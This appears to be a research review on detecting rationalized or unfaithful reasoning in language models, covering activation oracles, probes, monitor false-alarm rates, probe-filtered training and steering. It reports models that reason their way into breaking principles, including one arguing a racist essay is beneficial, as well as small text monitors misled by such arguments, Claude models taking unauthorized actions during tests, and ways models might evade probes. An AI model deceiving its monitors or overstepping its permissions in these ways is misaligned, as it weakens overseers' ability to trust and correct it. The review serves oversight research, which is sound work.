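A default answer can also hide information that the oracle has. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle was 50% accurate. But when the researchers scored each case by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No", the AUC was 0.83. Jo counted only the words the oracle produced, so this scoring might reveal a difference between the walking and driving runs.

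Bauer and colleagues describe three other problems. Oracles invent details, give answers too vague to check, and sometimes reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle that reconstructs the text adds little to a text monitor, which can read the text directly.

Repeating the question helps filter out invented answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. They also gave oracles extra training on narrow tasks, but these oracles consistently did no better than a simple linear probe. A probe may still be the better tool for a fixed question, such as whether the model has settled on its answer.

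#### Use in production

A related method produces descriptions without a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. If the rebuilt vector closely matches the original, the description has preserved much of the original's information. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

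Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The update describes the tools as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company wants them partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

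None of this is yet a working detector of rationalization. The research organization Transluce aims to build one. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists whether a model's reasoning is a rationalization among the questions that a future oversight model should answer.

### How many flagged responses are real cases

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. The error rates of a misuse monitor illustrate this. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

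Suppose a rationalization detector had the same error rates and read 100,000 responses, of which 1% were rationalizations. It would flag 780 of the 1,000 real cases. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,000, which is 990 false alarms. Only 780 of the 1,770 flagged responses, or 44%, would be real. In general, if *s* is the share of real cases the detector catches, *f* is its false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of responses that are real cases:

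share of flags that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Real cases among all responses (%) | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31,200 | 600 | 98 |
| 1 | 780 | 990 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 78 | 999 | 7 |

The first row is realistic for easy exam questions, since the probe on DeepSeek-R1 indicated a stable answer from the start in 41% of responses. Nearly every flag would be correct, but most would be for harmless cases in which the model knew the answer and explained it at length. A developer would care more about rarer cases, such as a model that justifies breaking its instructions. If those occur once in 1,000 responses, about 13 of every 14 flags are false. The probes that predict which hints a model will follow would do worse, because they are much less accurate than this hypothetical detector.

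A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates read the 1,770 flagged responses in the middle row. It would keep about 608 real cases and 10 false alarms, so 98% of the remaining flags would be real. Together, the two detectors would miss about 392 of the 1,000 real cases. But two text monitors may make the same mistakes, because a persuasive argument can mislead both.

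### When training produces the rationalization

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested how persuasive such arguments can be. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a preference, then instructed it to follow principles that required the opposite. In one of five versions, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, then told it to consider the user's intent and the risks. In the other four, they rewarded a preference for risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs.

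Over ten rounds of training, the model broke the principles more and more often. Its reasoning increasingly misread them or played them down until they seemed to allow what training had rewarded. One response argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how motivated each piece of reasoning was on a scale of 1 to 5, and its ratings were within one point of a human's in 46 of 50 cases.

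They then used another copy of Llama 3 8B as a text monitor. It judged each response twice, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. In a growing number of cases, the monitor caught the violation when given only the answer but approved the response when also given the reasoning.

The number of these cases grows partly because a model that breaks the principles more often gives the monitor more violations to miss. The count also leaves out any violations that the monitor caught only because it had read the reasoning, so it doesn't show the overall effect of reading the reasoning. The researchers ran each experiment once, on about 60 test questions per setting.

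A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did far better and was misled in this way on at most two of 60 responses, however long the training had lasted. Howe and Carroll object that developers can't afford to run large monitors on everything, and that a small monitor won't pass a response on to a larger one if the argument has misled it. One inexpensive remedy, based on their own design, might be to have the small monitor also judge the answer alone and pass on any response where its two verdicts differ.

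Motivated reasoning overlaps with post-hoc rationalization, but Howe and Carroll distinguish it from unfaithfulness, because a biased argument can still reflect how the model reached its answer. They didn't examine activations, so they can't tell whether the model had settled on its answer before it began reasoning. In four of the five settings, the prompt also told the model to say which answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer. Without that instruction, motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less steadily.

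Frontier models have shown similar behaviour outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Filtering out reasoning written after commitment

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe during reinforcement learning to discourage a model from padding its reasoning. Their method, ProFIL, has five steps:

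1. Let the original model write responses, and force an answer after every step. The first step that yields the correct answer is the commitment point, and every later step counts as padding.
2. Train an attention probe to recognize padding from the original model's activations, then freeze both the probe and a copy of that model.
3. Start reinforcement learning. The model in training writes eight responses to each question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
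4. Run the frozen copy over the text of each response, and use the probe to score its activations.
5. If the average score reaches a threshold, set the response's reward to 0 and leave it out of the update.

The training method, called GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group. Let *k* be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *r* be its reward before filtering. The weight it gets in the update, called its advantage, is:

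*A* = *k* × (*kr* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight filtered rewards. A positive advantage makes similar responses more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose four of the eight responses are correct, and the probe flags two of those four. Without the filter, *μ* and *σ* are both 0.5, so correct responses get +1 and wrong ones get −1. With the filter, only two responses keep their reward, so *μ* falls to 0.25 and *σ* to 0.43. The two unflagged correct responses now get +1.73, the wrong ones get −0.58 and the flagged ones get 0. Training therefore never pushes the model directly away from padding, but the model learns more from correct responses with little padding. As a side effect, a wrong response that the probe flags also gets 0, so it isn't penalized as usual.

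#### What changed

Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary reinforcement learning on two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell shows the result without ProFIL, then with it.

| Task | Test questions | Flagged as padding (%) | Accuracy (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 2,351 / 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 26.7 / 7.6 | 21.4 / 18.3 | 12,382 / 11,875 |
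| ToolUse (tool calls) | 68 | 52.7 / 46.8 | 52.9 / 55.9 | 1,248 / 1,018 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 500 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 62.4 / 62.4 | 4,973 / 5,240 |

The paper reports that padding fell by between 11% and 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three flagged responses to none on GSM8K. On MMLU-Redux, flagged responses fell from eight to four, and on ToolUse the difference is within the margin of error. The convincing result is on LiveCodeBench, where flagged responses fell from 35 to 10.

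Accuracy on LiveCodeBench also fell, from 28 correct solutions to 24, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper's main results instead use the best score reached during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different ranking.

Rewarding shorter responses did not work. A length penalty cut the LiveCodeBench responses to 11,349 characters, but the share flagged rose to 37.4%. The penalty presumably removed useful reasoning along with some of the padding.

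Parekh and Goyal measured success with the same probe they used in training, so they also had judge models evaluate the responses from the text alone. One judge rated 49% of ordinary LiveCodeBench responses as faithful, compared with 73% of ProFIL responses. The full paper identifies this judge as GPT-4.1, while the conference abstract of *Drop the Act* names Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second judge compared pairs of responses and rated the ordinary one as more padded in 71% of GSM8K pairs but only 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs.

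### Could a model learn to evade the probe?

A model trained against a detector may learn to avoid detection while behaving as before. Howe and Carroll cite earlier work in which a model penalized for the content of its reasoning learned to obscure that reasoning. If the detector is a probe, the model could change either its activations or its text.

ProFIL blocks the first option by design. The probe reads only the activations of the frozen copy, not those of the model in training, and the frozen copy's activations depend entirely on the text. To check for evasion, Parekh and Goyal used forced answering to label new LiveCodeBench responses and tested whether the frozen probe could still tell padded responses from clean ones. It separated them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, before, during and after training. A new probe that read the trained model's own activations also found less padding,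 6.9% compared with 29.0% for the ordinary model.

The second option is harder to exclude. Without ProFIL, 72% of heavily padded responses restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", but with ProFIL none did. The model may have stopped repeating itself, or it may have learned to disguise the repetition. The audit supports the view that it stopped, because forced answering should have exposed disguised repetition that the probe missed.

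But the audit misses rationalization that forced answering doesn't count as padding, including two important kinds. One is a short justification, where a model settles on an answer while reading the question and defends it in a single step. No text then follows the commitment point, so there is nothing to flag.

The other is the defence of a wrong answer. Commitment here means the first correct forced answer, so a response that never gets one has no commitment point, and all its steps count as clean. This would usually happen when a model adopts a false hint and invents reasons for it. The model would lose its reward for being wrong, but such cases would not have trained the probe to recognize the invented reasons. A model could therefore keep rationalizing without having to evade the probe. This matters most on tasks where nobody can check the answer, since a developer would most need the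 detector there.

Under the same definition, a response has to reach a correct answer before any of its steps can count as padding, so the probe may partly detect correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, the third of ordinary responses with the highest padding scores were right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the lowest third. Parekh and Goyal interpret this as a "confidence ritual", in which the model elaborates on problems it has already solved. That may be true, but the definition makes some correlation unavoidable. If the probe does respond to correctness, the filter will sometimes withhold reward from good solutions. Training the probe only on responses that end correctly would reduce this problem.

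Using a detector in training makes it less useful afterwards. A low score is weaker evidence against rationalization if the model has learned to produce low scores. Developers who train against one detector would need to keep another out of training to check the result.

### Steering towards faithful reasoning

Steering can change a model's reasoning without training the model against a detector. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, reports that reasoning models partly encode faithfulness as linear directions in their middle and later layers. Steering along these directions recovered up to 46% of lost monitorability, with side effects below 5%. Steering methods that didn't rely on the model's own responses worked about as well as those that did.

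The best result was 46%, so more than half of the loss remained in every setting. Steering also doesn't help with every form of the problem. When Parekh and Goyal tried it against padding on LiveCodeBench, 9–10% of responses were flagged at every strength they tested, compared with 8% without steering. The unsteered rate was already far below the 26.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training works better than steering.

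Steering can also make a model mention a cause more often without making its account more accurate. If a steered model says that it followed a professor's hint, the statement helps a monitor only if the hint affected the answer. Researchers could test this by steering the model on questions where the hint makes no difference. If the model still says it followed the hint, the steering is making it report an influence that wasn't there.
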